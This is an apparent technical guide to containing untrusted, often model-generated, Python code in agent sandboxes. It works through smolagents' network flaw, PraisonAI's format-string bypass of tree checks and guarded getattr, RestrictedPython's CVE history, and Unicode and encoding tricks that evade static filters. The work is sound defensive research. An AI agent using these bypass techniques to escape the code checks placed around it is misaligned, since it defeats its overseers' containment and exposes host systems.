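Functions that load objects are easier to overlook. `pandas` and `numpy` can read pickle files. A pickle file can name functions for Python to call while rebuilding the stored object, so loading one can run code. The Hugging Face reference warns of this risk for its remote executors, which by default exchange data as JSON and reject anything that would need pickle. If untrusted code can supply the file, a function that loads pickles is about as dangerous as `exec`.

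Permitting `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, also permits network connections. In *Submit #752774*, Choco094late (2026) reported to the vulnerability database VulDB that the smolagents interpreter placed no limit on where permitted networking modules could connect. VulDB accepted the report, and the flaw became CVE-2026-2654. It is a case of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses that only the server can reach. These can include other machines on a company's network and a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to the machines the provider hosts.

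Miggo, a security vendor, attributes the flaw to the sandbox's design rather than to any single line of code. The flaw arises only if the developer has authorized `requests`, which is not on the default list. When sandboxed code then calls `requests.get`, the interpreter checks that the function is permitted but doesn't check the address.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) states that the vendor did not respond when the reporter made contact. But the maintainers' general position is clear from the Roucher description of version 1.25.0, which says that the interpreter applies some restrictions, "can be bypassed" and offers only best-effort mitigation. On that view there is nothing to patch, because a developer who permits `requests` has permitted everything it can do. This seems fair, since an address filter inside the interpreter would be one more check in the same process as the code it restricts,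 and the maintainers can't know which addresses are sensitive in somebody else's network.

The vulnerability databases disagree about which versions are affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) gives 1.24.0 as the last affected version and names no fixed one. The security company Snyk's page for the next release, *smolagents@1.25.0*, lists every version as vulnerable. A scanner that relies on OSV's range will stop warning after an upgrade to 1.25.0, even though Snyk knows of no fix. A developer should assume that permitted code can contact anything the process can contact, and either remove `requests` from the permitted imports or use controls outside the interpreter to limit network access.

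### An audit of the allowlist

A defender can find most exposed modules automatically by starting from each permitted module and following its attributes:

```
for each permitted module M:
    start a fresh process
    import M and every submodule in its package
    seen  = {M}
    queue = [(M, name of M)]

    while queue is not empty:
        (X, path) = remove the first item from queue
        for each (name, value) in the namespace of X:
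            if value is a module and is not in seen:
                new_path = path + "." + name
                record that M reaches value by new_path
                add value to seen
                add (value, new_path) to the end of queue

report every recorded module that is not on the permitted list
report every record that is absent from the previous audit
```

The walk adds new modules to the end of the queue, so it visits modules in order of their distance in attributes, and the first path it records to each is a shortest one. It reads each namespace directly because normal attribute access can run code in some modules. Importing a package's submodules also runs their code, so the audit should run in a disposable process that holds no secrets.

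The audit imports every submodule because many packages delay loading them. NumPy 2, for example, loads `numpy.ma` only when a program first accesses it, so a walk that started right after `import numpy` could miss the route from the Agenta case.

These are some of the paths that such a walk turns up:

| Permitted module | Module reached | Path | Would an underscore rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
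| `random` | `os` | `random._os` | Yes |
| `collections` | `sys` | `collections._sys` | Yes |
| `re` | `sys` | `re.enum.sys` | No |
| `json` | `codecs` | `json.codecs` | No |
| `numpy` | `inspect` | `numpy.ma.core.inspect` | No |

The last column depends on the environment, so the defender should try each path inside the real one and print the module at the end of it. If the module's name appears, the path is open. The most urgent results are `os`, `sys`, `builtins`, `importlib` and `subprocess`, because each gives access to files, to other programs or to further modules. If only an attribute rule or a check on returned values blocks the path from a permitted module to one of these, the environment relies on that rule or check to contain the code.

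The audit has to run again after every upgrade of Python or a permitted package, because developers rearrange imports without treating that as an interface change. In Python 3.11, `datetime` exposes `sys`. Python 3.12 moved the code that needed it into another file, and the attribute disappeared. That change helped, but a later one could expose another module, and release notes seldom mention either kind. A team can pin its package versions and make its build fail whenever the audit reports a new module.

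### What the walk misses

The walk finds only modules that are already in a namespace. It can miss a module that a function imports, because an import statement inside a function runs only when someone calls the function. Python's lazy imports, introduced in PEP 810, also postpone loading and leave a placeholder in the module's place until then. A contributor to *Concerns about `-X lazy_imports=none`*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, wanted to stop the package installer pip from importing anything at a sensitive moment. The contributor suggests an audit hook, a function that the interpreter calls whenever certain events occur, including imports, and says it should catch both kinds of import. A defender can use the same hook to log imports while testing the permitted functions, but the log will include only the imports that the tests trigger.

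Some functions import whatever module the caller names. For example, `pandas` lets the caller pass the name of a plotting library as a string, then imports the module with that name. No attribute leads from `pandas` to that module before the import, so the walk can't find it.

A fresh process also lacks the submodules that other parts of the host load in production, so the walk is worth repeating in a copy of the real service that has handled some typical requests.

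The pseudocode follows only modules that sit directly in another module's namespace. It skips modules inside lists and dictionaries, and routes through classes, frames and the `__builtins__` entry in each Python-written module. An extended version could cover these, but in ordinary Python it would soon list everything in the process, which would be accurate but little help in choosing between imports.

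Most importantly, the walk finds modules but doesn't check what their functions do. `pandas` could read files even if it exposed no other module. Somebody has to go through the documentation of each permitted package and note the functions that open files or connections, load pickles, import by name, or evaluate text as code. This takes a few minutes for a module like `statistics` but may take days for `pandas`, and it has to be repeated for each new release.

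### Offer a few functions instead of a module

If the code needs only one or two operations from a library, the host can provide them as functions and leave the library off the import list. Williams recommends this for agents. He would let the model's code handle logic, arithmetic and text and call other agents and tools, while developers write constrained tools for databases, the internet and other services. The smolagents interpreter accepts such functions through its `additional_functions` parameter, according to the Hugging Face reference.

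Suppose an agent needs exchange rates. A host that permits `requests` lets it contact any address, whereas this function lets it ask one service about three currencies:

```python
CURRENCIES = {"USD", "EUR", "GBP"}

def exchange_rate(currency):
    if type(currency) is not str or currency not in CURRENCIES:
        raise ValueError("unknown currency")
    reply = requests.get(RATES_SERVICE + currency,
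                         timeout=5, allow_redirects=False)
    return float(reply.json()["rate"])
```

The caller chooses only the currency, not the address, and the function doesn't follow redirects, which could send the request elsewhere. It accepts only a plain string because untrusted code can define a subclass of `str` that produces a different address when Python joins the two parts of the address. It returns a number because a `requests` response object holds a reference to the object that fetched it, which can send further requests. Similarly, a function that returned a `pandas` table would give untrusted code the table's methods for writing files.

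A reviewer can read these few lines and decide whether they are safe, which nobody can do for the whole of `requests`. The function's behaviour also changes less when the library changes. However, this approach is less flexible, because the developer has to foresee what the agent will need, describe each function to the model, and write another whenever a task calls for it. With only a few functions, the agent also has fewer operations to combine in one snippet.

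Wrapping doesn't make the restricted environment a boundary either. If the environment's attribute checks fail, the untrusted code can reach `requests` and the set of permitted currencies through `exchange_rate.__globals__`, then use the library or add to the set. The host can remove that route by keeping the function in the host process and accepting only a plain-text currency code from the process that runs the untrusted code.

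A few wrapped functions are the better choice for an agent that looks up rates, books meetings or queries an order database, and the import list can shrink to `math` and little else. Wrapping is impractical for an agent that explores data, because its developer would have to reproduce hundreds of `pandas` functions and the wrapped version would need nearly as much review as the original. It makes more sense to permit `pandas`, assume that the code can do anything the process can do, and run it in a process that holds only the data it is meant to analyse.

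## Test whether a static check sees the program that will run

Import lists and guarded objects act while untrusted code is running, whereas a static check acts before it starts. That only helps if the program it inspects is the one Python executes, and Python transforms a program several times on the way from bytes to behaviour:

```
bytes --decode--> text --tokenize--> tokens --parse--> syntax tree
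      --compile--> bytecode --execute--> operations, many of them in C
```

A text filter searches the decoded text, and a tree check examines the syntax tree. Either can miss an operation that takes its final form later.

A safe way to look for such gaps is to forbid something harmless. For example, a host can set its static check to reject the function `len` and the string method `upper`, but leave both working. If a program passes the check and still uses `len` to get 3 from `'abc'`, or `upper` to turn it into `'ABC'`, the check has missed a forbidden call, and the same trick could hide a call to `open`.

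### Bytes that decode into different code

Python source code is stored as bytes, which Python decodes into characters using an encoding. *PEP 263* (Lemburg and von Löwis, 2001), an accepted proposal for changing Python, let each file declare its own encoding in a comment on the first or second line. The comment must contain `coding:` or `coding=` followed by the encoding's name. Without a declaration, Python 3 assumes UTF-8.

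Python searches the comment for that pattern, so the encoding declaration can sit inside an ordinary sentence. *PEP 672* (Viktorin, 2021), a catalogue of ways to misuse Unicode in Python, shows a file that opens with what looks like a remark about typing Japanese. The remark selects the `unicode_escape` encoding, in which a backslash, a `u` and four hexadecimal digits stand for one character anywhere in the file. Some of the escapes in the file stand for quotation marks, so what an editor displays as one long string ends early, and the rest runs as code.

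The same encoding can disguise the name of a function:

```python
source = b"# coding: unicode_escape\nsize = l\\u0065n('abc')\n"

text = source.decode("utf-8")
"len" in text              # False

box = {}
exec(source, box)
box["size"]                # 3
```

The filter decoded the bytes as UTF-8 and found no `len`. Python followed the declaration, turned `\u0065` into the letter e, and called the function. If the host had run `text` instead of `source`, Python would have reported a syntax error, because Python 3 ignores the declaration in already decoded text, and a name can't contain a backslash. The trick therefore works only if the filter and Python decode the bytes differently.

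A language model's answer usually reaches the host as text, so a host that passes it straight to `exec` avoids the problem. But if the host scans the text, saves it to a file and runs that file in a second Python process, the second process reads the file as bytes and decodes them using any encoding declaration it finds, so it may run different code from what the host scanned.

### One name, several spellings

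Even a filter that searches correctly decoded text has to allow for every way of writing the same program. Here are four programs that use `len` or `upper`:

```
len ('abc')                      a space before the bracket
# a note<CR>len('abc')           <CR> stands for a carriage return
getattr('abc', '\x75pper')()     \x75 is the letter u
leⁿ('abc')                       a superscript n
```

The first gets past a filter that looks for `len(` because Python allows spaces between tokens, the words and symbols that make up code.

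The second exploits a filter that deletes comments before searching. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, a carriage return ends a line just as a line feed does, so the comment stops there and the call runs. But Python's regular expression `#.*` matches up to the next line feed, so a filter that removes comments with it also removes the call.

In the third, the parser replaces the escape with a letter when it builds the string, and `getattr` receives `'upper'`.

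The fourth involves Unicode, which has several versions of many letters, including bold, full-width and superscript ones. *PEP 3131* (von Löwis, 2007), which proposed allowing letters from other alphabets in Python names, specified that the parser should convert every name to NFKC, a standard form that replaces such variants with the plain letter. In Viktorin's example, a program assigns 8 to `xⁿ` and then reads it back from `xn`, because Python treats the two spellings as the same name.

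Despite this conversion, keywords such as `import` must appear exactly as the language defines them. Functions that take a name as a string don't convert it, so `getattr` fails if the string contains the single character "ﬁ" where the attribute has the letters f and i.

Some developers foresaw problems. Ka-Ping Yee's summary of the objections, which von Löwis included in the proposal, warns of "a new class of security exploits" and of code that is harder to inspect. It also lists the question of whether Python should require source code to be already normalized, which would have made Python reject `leⁿ`. Attackers have since used the feature. Veracode's *Malicious Actors Use Unicode Support in Python to Evade Detection* describes malicious code in which the name `self` appears in several mixtures of letter styles, all of which Python read as `self`.

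A filter could normalize the text itself, but applying NFKC to a whole program also changes the contents of its strings, for example from `'x²'` to `'x2'`. It is better to let Python parse the program and then inspect the result:

```python
ast.parse("leⁿ('abc')", mode="eval").body.func.id    # 'len'
```

The syntax tree contains normalized names and the final value of each string literal, without comments or spacing, so a tree check can recognize all four spellings. A tree check also avoids needless refusals. A text filter that searches for `upper` rejects a variable called `upper_limit`, and one that searches for `len(` rejects a comment that mentions `len(rows)`.

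### What the tree does not show

A tree check often looks for calls to forbidden functions, and it can easily spot the one in `len('abc')`. But a program can give the function another name first:

```python
measure = len
measure('abc')             # 3
```

This aliasing puts the name `measure` beneath the call node. A program can also pass `len` to `map`, which calls it from C. If a program puts `@` and a function's name above a definition, Python calls that function without any call node in the tree. The check should therefore reject the name `len` wherever it occurs. Even then, it can't detect the function if the program gets it from a list, an attribute or one of the host's tools.

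Jinja, a Python library for filling in web-page templates, had an aliasing flaw in its sandbox. The sandbox recognized calls to a string's `format` method and handled them safely. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475*, a template could store a reference to the method and pass it to a filter (a function that transforms a value), which then called it. None of Jinja's own filters did this, but an application's might. Jinja's *Changes* lists the fix under version 3.1.5, from December 2024.

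A static check can also miss names assembled at run time. In `getattr('abc', 'up' + 'per')`, the syntax tree contains `'up'` and `'per'` as separate constants, so searching it for `'upper'` finds nothing. Checking the bytecode catches this case because CPython's compiler joins the two constants and stores `'upper'` in the code object. But if the program puts one half in a variable, Python doesn't join them until run time, and the bytecode check misses the name too.

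The compiler can also change a name that appears in full in the tree. Inside a class, it rewrites names that begin with two underscores and don't end with two, so `x.__balance` in a class called `Account` becomes a lookup of `_Account__balance`. Suppose the check forbids `_Account__balance` to protect a private balance in the host's `Account` objects. Untrusted code can still read the balance by defining another class called `Account` and writing `x.__balance` inside it, because the forbidden name isn't in the tree. A rule against every leading underscore catches this, but a list of particular names doesn't.

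New syntax can open gaps too. The `match` statement, which arrived in Python 3.10, can fetch an attribute without a dot:

```python
match 'abc':
    case str(upper=method):
        method()           # 'ABC'
```

The syntax tree stores `upper` in a list attached to the pattern, so a check that inspects only attribute nodes misses it. An allowlist of node types would have rejected `match` until someone worked out what it could do.

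### A guard on getattr that other lookups bypass

Since a tree check can't find a name that doesn't exist yet, many hosts add a guard that acts at run time. They replace `getattr` in the builtins with a function that examines the finished name:

```python
def guarded(obj, name):
    if type(name) is not str or name == "upper":
        raise AttributeError(name)
    return getattr(obj, name)

box = {"__builtins__": {"getattr": guarded}}

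eval("getattr('abc', 'up' + 'per')()", box)    # AttributeError: upper
eval("'abc'.upper()", box)                     # 'ABC'
eval("'{0.upper}'.format('abc')", box)
                       # '<built-in method upper of str object at 0x...>'
```

The guard stops the first expression. The second succeeds because Python compiles the dot into an instruction that fetches the attribute through a C function, without looking up `getattr` in the builtins. The host can cover this case with the tree check, since a program that uses a dot has to write the attribute's name in its source. The guard handles names that the program computes and passes to `getattr`.

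RestrictedPython goes further by rewriting the syntax tree so that attribute access with a dot also passes through a guard function. Dot notation and `getattr` then get the same check, but only in code that RestrictedPython has rewritten.

A static check of untrusted code doesn't cover the library code it calls. In 2016 Jon Ribbens posted an experimental sandbox to Python's developer list and asked whether anyone could break it. It combined a syntax-tree check with guarded versions of `getattr` and `setattr`. Stinner expected to find a hole in the C code, but the sandbox had a simpler one. The guarded functions existed only in the untrusted code's namespace, while permitted modules still used the original `getattr`. One of these modules had a helper that copies attributes from one function to another, and untrusted code could use it to get a forbidden attribute.

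Stinner wrote that blocking the helper, or even its whole module, would not fix the root cause, because modules would still run outside the untrusted namespace. His own sandbox, pysandbox, did run modules inside that namespace, but people still found many vulnerabilities in the sandbox.

### How a format string looks up an attribute

The third expression above, which calls `format`, gets past the guard for another reason. The method fills in a template, so `'Dear {0}'.format('Ada')` gives `'Dear Ada'`. A template can select an argument by position, as here, or by name. After the number or name, a dot looks up an attribute and square brackets look up an item, as in `{0.name}` or `{0[city]}`, and a template can chain any number of these lookups. Python performs each in turn, converts the last object to text and inserts it.

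*PEP 3101* (Talin, 2006) proposed this system to replace the older `%` operator, which can look up items by key but not attributes. The draft would have refused names beginning with an underscore "to limit potential security issues". In the 2007 thread *Issues with PEP 3101 (string formatting)*, a developer who had dealt with such a rule in Zope 2 objected that it was "very hard to explain and justify" and that some underscore names are part of an object's public interface. Format strings can now access underscore names like any others. A participant in another 2007 thread, *Addition to PEP 3101*, describes the threat as format strings written by translators, webmasters or, less likely, end users.

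Nine years later, Ronacher (2016) wrote in *Be Careful with Python's New-Style String Format* that he had only realized the severity of the danger that day, when string formatting turned out to offer a way around Jinja's sandbox. His harmless example is the template `'class of {0} is {0.__class__}'`, which turns the number 42 into "class of 42 is <class 'int'>". He considers this fairly safe as long as the host passes in only numbers, strings and other objects implemented in C. If the host passes in an object from the application's own Python code, a template can follow its attributes to the module's settings. His second example reads a web application's secret key this way.

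In Ronacher's examples, the host chooses the objects and an untrusted user writes only the template. Untrusted code in a restricted environment has more control, because it can assemble a template at run time and pass it any object it holds.

### PraisonAI and PYSEC-2026-3533

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents, has an `execute_code` tool that runs Python in a subprocess. The tool's documented defence has three layers: a check of the syntax tree, a search of the text for forbidden patterns, and a restricted set of builtins with a guarded `getattr`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026), the default mode skips the text search, and string formatting bypasses the other two layers.

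The tree check compares its list of forbidden names with the attributes written after dots, the names of called functions and the contents of string constants. If a program writes `x.__class__` or `getattr(x, '__class__')`, the check rejects it. If the program assembles `'__class__'` from pieces, the check accepts it, but the guarded `getattr` refuses the finished name. A program that assembles the name and gives it to `format` avoids both:

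```python
line = "_" * 2
template = "{0." + line + "class" + line + "}"
template.format("abc")     # "<class 'str'>"
```

None of the constants here contains a forbidden name, and `format` wasn't on the list of forbidden calls. When the program runs, this happens:

1. Python joins the pieces into `{0.__class__}`. The forbidden name now exists for the first time, after the tree check has finished.
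2. Python looks up `format` on the template and calls it. The method is written in C.
3. The C code splits the field at the dot, into `0` and `__class__`, and takes the first argument, `'abc'`.
4. It fetches `__class__` by calling `PyObject_GetAttr`, CPython's internal function for attribute lookup. The guard is only an entry called `getattr` in a dictionary of builtins, and the C code doesn't use that dictionary.
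5. It converts the class to text and returns the text.

The technique works for every attribute on PraisonAI's blocklist, so a longer blocklist wouldn't have helped. Nor would switching the text search back on, since the assembled name isn't in the text either. (An earlier fix for another PraisonAI flaw had added `__self__` to the list, and a format string can read that too.)

A person normally has to approve each use of the tool, but an environment variable turns approval off. PraisonAI sets that variable in its fully autonomous mode, its chat bot launchers and its own workflow for sorting bug reports. In those settings, code influenced by prompt injection could run without anyone reading it first.

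OSV scores the flaw 6.5, or medium severity, and describes it only as a way for code to read attributes, not to execute anything it shouldn't. `format` returns text, so the program above gets a description of the class, which it can't call. Python's `string.Formatter` class has a method that returns the object itself, but PraisonAI's tree check blocks the import needed to use it. According to the advisory, another route may exist, which would raise the estimated score to about 8.8 because the subprocess has no limits on system calls. The advisory's demonstration reads two harmless facts about a tuple.

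A similar flaw in the asteval library allowed more than reading. The library evaluates Python by walking the syntax tree, and it processed formatted strings by building a template that the program partly controlled and calling `format` on it. NVD's *CVE-2025-24359* states that this let an attacker execute arbitrary Python code in versions before 1.0.6. RestrictedPython's flaw was closer to the PraisonAI case. OSV's *GHSA-xjw2-6jm9-rf67* (2023) describes an attacker reading every object that a template can reach, and rates the severity 8.3. A defender should take "read only" as a description of what the researcher managed, because a later researcher may manage more.

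### Fixing the lookup

PraisonAI fixed the flaw in version 1.6.59. The advisory had suggested three remedies, and anyone with a similar check will face the same choice.

The simplest fix is to reject calls to `format` and to `format_map`, a related method that takes its values from a dictionary. This also blocks harmless formatting, but little is lost because programs can use f-strings, whose expressions are part of the source. In `f'{x.upper}'`, the parser turns the part in braces into an ordinary attribute node that the check can examine. The rule must cover methods, because a check that compares only the plain names of called functions won't match `template.format(...)`, where `format` is an attribute. Rejecting the attribute wherever it appears also stops a program from storing the method under another name and calling it later.

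Another suggestion, replacing `str` in the builtins with a subclass that has a safer `format`, would not work on its own. A quoted string is always an instance of Python's original `str`, whatever the name `str` refers to, so it keeps the original `format` method. The host would have to intercept the method calls.

Jinja took that approach. Version 2.8.1, which Ronacher released on the day he wrote his warning, applied the sandbox's attribute rules to format strings. His article includes a formatter that does the same for other programs. It replaces the step that fetches attributes with one that rejects names beginning with an underscore, and a comment in the code advises extending the rule to names such as `cr_frame`. Jinja needed further fixes for `format_map` in 2019 and, after the aliasing flaw, for the `attr` filter in 2025. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* explains that the filter returned a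 string's ordinary `format` method without going through the sandbox.

The advisory's remaining suggestion is to stop claiming that the tool's Python-level checks provide security, and to tell users that they need external isolation. Users would lose no functionality, and this is the only one of the three suggestions that doesn't depend on finding every other function that can look up an attribute.

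### Decode once, check the tree, compile that tree

The mismatches in decoding and spelling have a clean solution. The host should decode the program once, parse it once, check the resulting tree and compile that same tree:

```python
def prepare(data):
    text = data.decode("utf-8")
    tree = ast.parse(text)
    check(tree)                   # raises an exception to reject the program
    return compile(tree, "<untrusted>", "exec")
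```

Python runs the code object that this function returns and does not reread the bytes or the text, so an encoding declaration has no effect. If the program arrives as text, the host can skip the first line.

The check has to come after every change to the program. A model's answer often mixes explanation with code, so the host has to extract the code, and it may also add a line or fill in a value. If the host does any of this after the check, it runs a program that was never checked. The same can happen if the host checks a file and later runs it by name, because another process could change the file in between.

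If the code will run in a separate process, the host can send it as text and have that process call `prepare` before executing anything. If the code has to be a file, the host can save it as UTF-8 with a byte-order mark, three bytes at the start that identify the encoding. Lemburg and von Löwis specified that Python must then reject the file if it declares any other encoding.

The rule guarantees that the check and the interpreter work from the same tree. It doesn't guarantee that the tree reveals what each name will refer to, and the later rows of this table have weaker remedies for that reason:

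| Trick | What the checker sees | What Python runs | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding declaration | `l\u0065n('abc')` | `len('abc')` | Decode once and never return to the bytes | Every trick below |
| Carriage return in a comment | A comment | A comment, then a call | Check the tree | Nothing of this kind |
| Escape in a string | `'\x75pper'` | `'upper'` | Check the values of constants in the tree | Strings that the program assembles |
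| Unicode variant | `leⁿ` | `len` | Check names in the tree | Look-alike letters from other alphabets, which can still mislead a human reader |
| Alias | A call to `measure` | A call to `len` | Reject the name `len` everywhere | Functions that the program gets from another object |
| Name assembled at run time | `'up'` and `'per'` | A lookup of `upper` | Guard `getattr` | Lookups that don't use the guard |
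| Private name in a class | `__balance` | `_Account__balance` | Reject all leading underscores | Sensitive names without an underscore |
| Attribute in a `match` pattern | A pattern, with no attribute node | A lookup of `upper` | Permit only node types that someone has reviewed | New uses of permitted nodes |
| Dot notation | `x.upper` | A lookup that bypasses the guarded `getattr` | Check attribute nodes, or rewrite them to call a guard | Lookups inside libraries and C code |
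| Library helper | A call to a permitted function | A lookup with the original `getattr` | Remove the helper | Other helpers |
| Format string | Harmless constants and a call to `format` | A lookup in C | Reject `format` and `format_map`, or intercept them | Other C functions that take attribute names as text |

Strings that a program passes to `eval` or `exec` need the same treatment, because each is a new program that appears in the first program's syntax tree only as a constant or a variable. The host should withhold both functions or replace them with versions that call `prepare`.

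All of this is easy to test with `len` and `upper`. The tester adds them to the forbidden names in a copy of the service, leaves them working at run time, and submits one harmless program for each row of the table. The programs should use the same entry point as real requests, because calling the checking function directly won't reveal a second decoding later in the service. The set should also include a plain program such as `size = 3`, which the service ought to accept, since a check that rejects everything would otherwise pass every test. It's worth rerunning the tests after every Python upgrade, in case the new version has added syntax that the check doesn't handle.

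## Decide what a static check may be trusted with

If the host compiles the same tree it checked, the checker and the interpreter work from the same program. The checker still has to predict what that program will do, which no checker can do correctly for every program. Better engineering can't remove this mathematical limit, but the host can choose which kind of mistake its checker makes.

### Why no checker is always right

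Suppose someone offers a function called `never_calls_len`. It accepts the source of any program, always returns an answer, and returns `True` exactly when the program would never call `len`, which again stands in for something dangerous. A developer could then use it to find out whether any calculation ever finishes:

```python
def finishes(p):
    # p only adds, subtracts, compares and loops
    q = p + "\nlen('abc')"
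    return not never_calls_len(q)
```

The program `p` never calls `len` itself, so `q` can call it only on the added last line, and Python reaches that line only if `p` finishes. `never_calls_len(q)` is therefore `False` if `p` finishes and `True` if `p` runs for ever. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. This is the halting problem, and its impossibility follows from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. It applies even to programs as simple as `p`, because addition, subtraction, comparison and loops are enough to express any computation. So `never_calls_len` can't exist, and the same argument rules out a function that can always determine whether a program will open a file or read a particular attribute.

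In practice, a host stops a program after a few seconds, so it can determine whether the program calls `len` in that time. In general, though, the host does this by running the program and watching it, which is the job of a run-time guard.

### Refuse what the checker cannot prove safe

The argument rules out a checker that always answers, refuses every harmful program and accepts every harmless one. A checker can still do the first two if it refuses any program that it can't prove harmless. Computer scientists call this conservative analysis, and it also refuses some useful programs. A rule against `while`, for example, rejects a loop that halves a number until it reaches one, although that loop always ends.

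To make such a proof possible, the host chooses a set of objects that it considers harmless, such as numbers and lists of numbers. It then has to establish two things:

- Every object that the program starts with is in the set.
- Every permitted operation on objects in the set has no forbidden effect and produces another object in the set.

If both are true, the program can't obtain anything outside the set, however many steps it takes. The checker doesn't have to determine which branches will run or whether the program will finish. Adding and comparing whole numbers meets the second condition. Unrestricted attribute access fails it if the set includes a string, because `'abc'.__class__` produces a class.

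This is the main argument for a small permitted sublanguage, a short list of allowed syntax, functions and modules with everything else refused. A person can examine every item on that list. A blocklist requires the second condition to hold for everything in Python that it leaves out, including whatever the next version adds.

Even with a small sublanguage, the proof depends on the objects the program uses. When a program evaluates `a + b`, Python calls a method of one of the two objects, and whoever wrote that object's class decided what the method does. The line `order['status'] = 'paid'` changes a value in memory if `order` is a dictionary, but it may update a customer's record if `order` comes from a database library. A host that passes in such an object breaks the first condition without changing the checker. The proof also assumes that the interpreter carries out each permitted operation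 correctly.

### How RestrictedPython rewrites a program

RestrictedPython has applied this idea to ordinary Python for more than twenty years. Its documentation compares the approach with the Ravenscar profile, a subset of Ada for safety-critical systems. A host program calls RestrictedPython's `compile_restricted` instead of Python's `compile`. The function parses the program, rejects syntax outside the subset, rewrites the rest of the syntax tree and compiles the result.

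Suppose a user submits this loop:

```python
for line in order.lines:
    order.total = order.total + line[0]
```

After rewriting, it looks roughly like this:

```python
for line in _getiter_(_getattr_(order, 'lines')):
    _write_(order).total = _getattr_(order, 'total') + _getitem_(line, 0)
```

Each operation that touches an object now passes through a guard function. The host has to supply these functions in the global dictionary, according to RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* and RestrictedPython's *Basic usage*:

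| Name | When the rewritten code uses it | What the host's version should do |
|---|---|---|
| `_getattr_` | Reading an attribute | Return the value or raise an exception |
| `_getitem_` | Reading an item by index or key | Return the item or raise an exception |
| `_write_` | Before changing an object | Return the object if the program may change it, otherwise raise an exception |
| `_getiter_` | Starting a `for` loop or comprehension | Return an iterator over the object |
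| `_iter_unpack_sequence_` | Splitting each item of a loop into several variables | Apply the same iteration rule to the parts |
| `_print_` | Calling `print` | Create an object that collects the text |

The host also supplies a reduced `__builtins__` dictionary, an `__import__` function that controls modules and, if programs need it, a guarded `getattr`.

RestrictedPython controls when guards run but leaves the host to define what they allow. The package includes a default `_getattr_` that blocks names beginning with an underscore and the `format` method of strings. However, the documentation's `print` example sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`, and if a host copied that line, its guard would block nothing. The documentation also describes `default_guarded_getiter`, despite its name, as an "unguarded variant" of `_getiter_`.

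RestrictedPython's documentation says it is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment" and recommends other measures to protect the application and the server. RestrictedPython provides "only the raw material", and the host must write the policy. It supports only CPython, and since version 4.0 it has warned users of other interpreters that running it there is not safe.

The maintainers have also accepted that a conservative check rejects some harmless code. RestrictedPython's change log records that version 4.0 permitted the `...` statement, which does nothing, in May 2019. Version 5.0 withdrew it four months later because nobody had fully checked its security implications, and programs could not use it again until version 8.2 in May 2026. Its absence probably affected few users, but the same caution applied to a popular feature would cause much more disruption.

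### Where RestrictedPython's assumptions failed

Researchers reported four flaws in RestrictedPython between 2023 and 2025, and others followed in 2026. Most of the five below came from an assumption about permitted objects or the interpreter that turned out to be wrong:

| Flaw | What RestrictedPython relied on | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | Sensitive attributes begin with an underscore | Frame attributes don't | 5.3 and 6.1 |
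| CVE-2023-41039 | Every attribute read passes through the guard | String formatting reads attributes itself | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | Exceptions and the `string` module reveal nothing protected | Both gave indirect access to protected information | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | CPython executes permitted syntax correctly | A bug in `try/except*` confused the types of objects | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | Programs can't redefine a guard | The check skipped one kind of function argument | 8.3 |

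Ubuntu's security notice *USN-7355-1* covers the first four flaws. It warns that the frame and `except*` flaws might let an attacker run arbitrary code, and that the other two might leak sensitive information.

The 2024 flaw involved `obj`, an attribute that Python 3.10 added to the exception it raises when an attribute lookup fails. `obj` holds the object that Python searched, so a program that catches the exception may get an object that the host never meant to give it. RestrictedPython's maintainers had audited the 3.10 change log in 2021 and concluded that nothing in it required action, which suggests how hard it is to recognize a security problem in a feature meant to improve error messages.

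In the `except*` case, the checker analyzed the program correctly. Debian's *CVE-2025-22153* attributes the problem to CPython versions from 3.11 until 3.13.2. RestrictedPython had allowed the syntax since 2022, and its maintainers responded by removing support for it, though according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), they thought the proper fix belonged in Python itself.

RestrictedPython refuses function arguments with names such as `_getitem_` or `_write_`, because they would replace the host's guards inside the function. NVD's *CVE-2026-55830 Detail* reports that this check missed positional-only arguments, which Python added in version 3.8. An allowlist of syntax doesn't protect against this kind of change, because function definitions were already on the list when Python added the new type of argument.

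The 2023 and 2024 flaws both involved the `string` module, and programs could exploit the first through its `Formatter` class. For hosts that have not upgraded to fix the later flaw, GCVE, another vulnerability database, suggests withholding the module if the application doesn't need it. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, from a project for shared virtual worlds that users program in Python, says the developers removed `string` from their permitted list because one of its methods used Python's original `getattr`. Agenta's decision to permit `numpy` was a similar mistake by a host, and no fix to RestrictedPython could have corrected it.

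A developer also needs to check which version is installed. Debian's *Information on source package restrictedpython* lists another flaw, CVE-2026-76825, and marks the packages in the bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable to both that flaw and the gap in the argument check.

### Three systems that check a model's code

Several recent systems use similar checks on code from a language model. Each can easily handle a refusal, so conservative checking is more attractive there than it would be for a person whose script won't run.

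DrugClaw is an agent that answers questions about medicines from 57 data sources. For each lookup, a model writes a short program that queries one source. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejects nine kinds of syntax, including `while` loops, class definitions and lambdas. It permits only four imports (`json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`) and a short list of builtins. When the program runs, a proxy around the data source blocks access to dunder attributes, and a timer stops programs that take too long. If the program fails any of these checks, DrugClaw calls the source's standard retrieval function instead, so the search can continue.

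The checker refused fewer than 1% of the generated programs, so its restrictions rarely interfered with the model's work. This rate doesn't measure security, because a checker that accepted every program would have refused none, and these programs came from ordinary runs in which nobody was attacking the checker.

The design is also looser than the word "sublanguage" suggests. Its syntax rule is a blocklist, so new kinds of statement pass until somebody adds them to the list. Banning `while` doesn't rule out endless loops, so DrugClaw still needs its timer. A `for` loop over a list, for example, never ends if its body keeps adding items to that list. Wang and colleagues describe the proxy as a wrapper around the data source, so a developer who copies the design should audit the four permitted modules separately.

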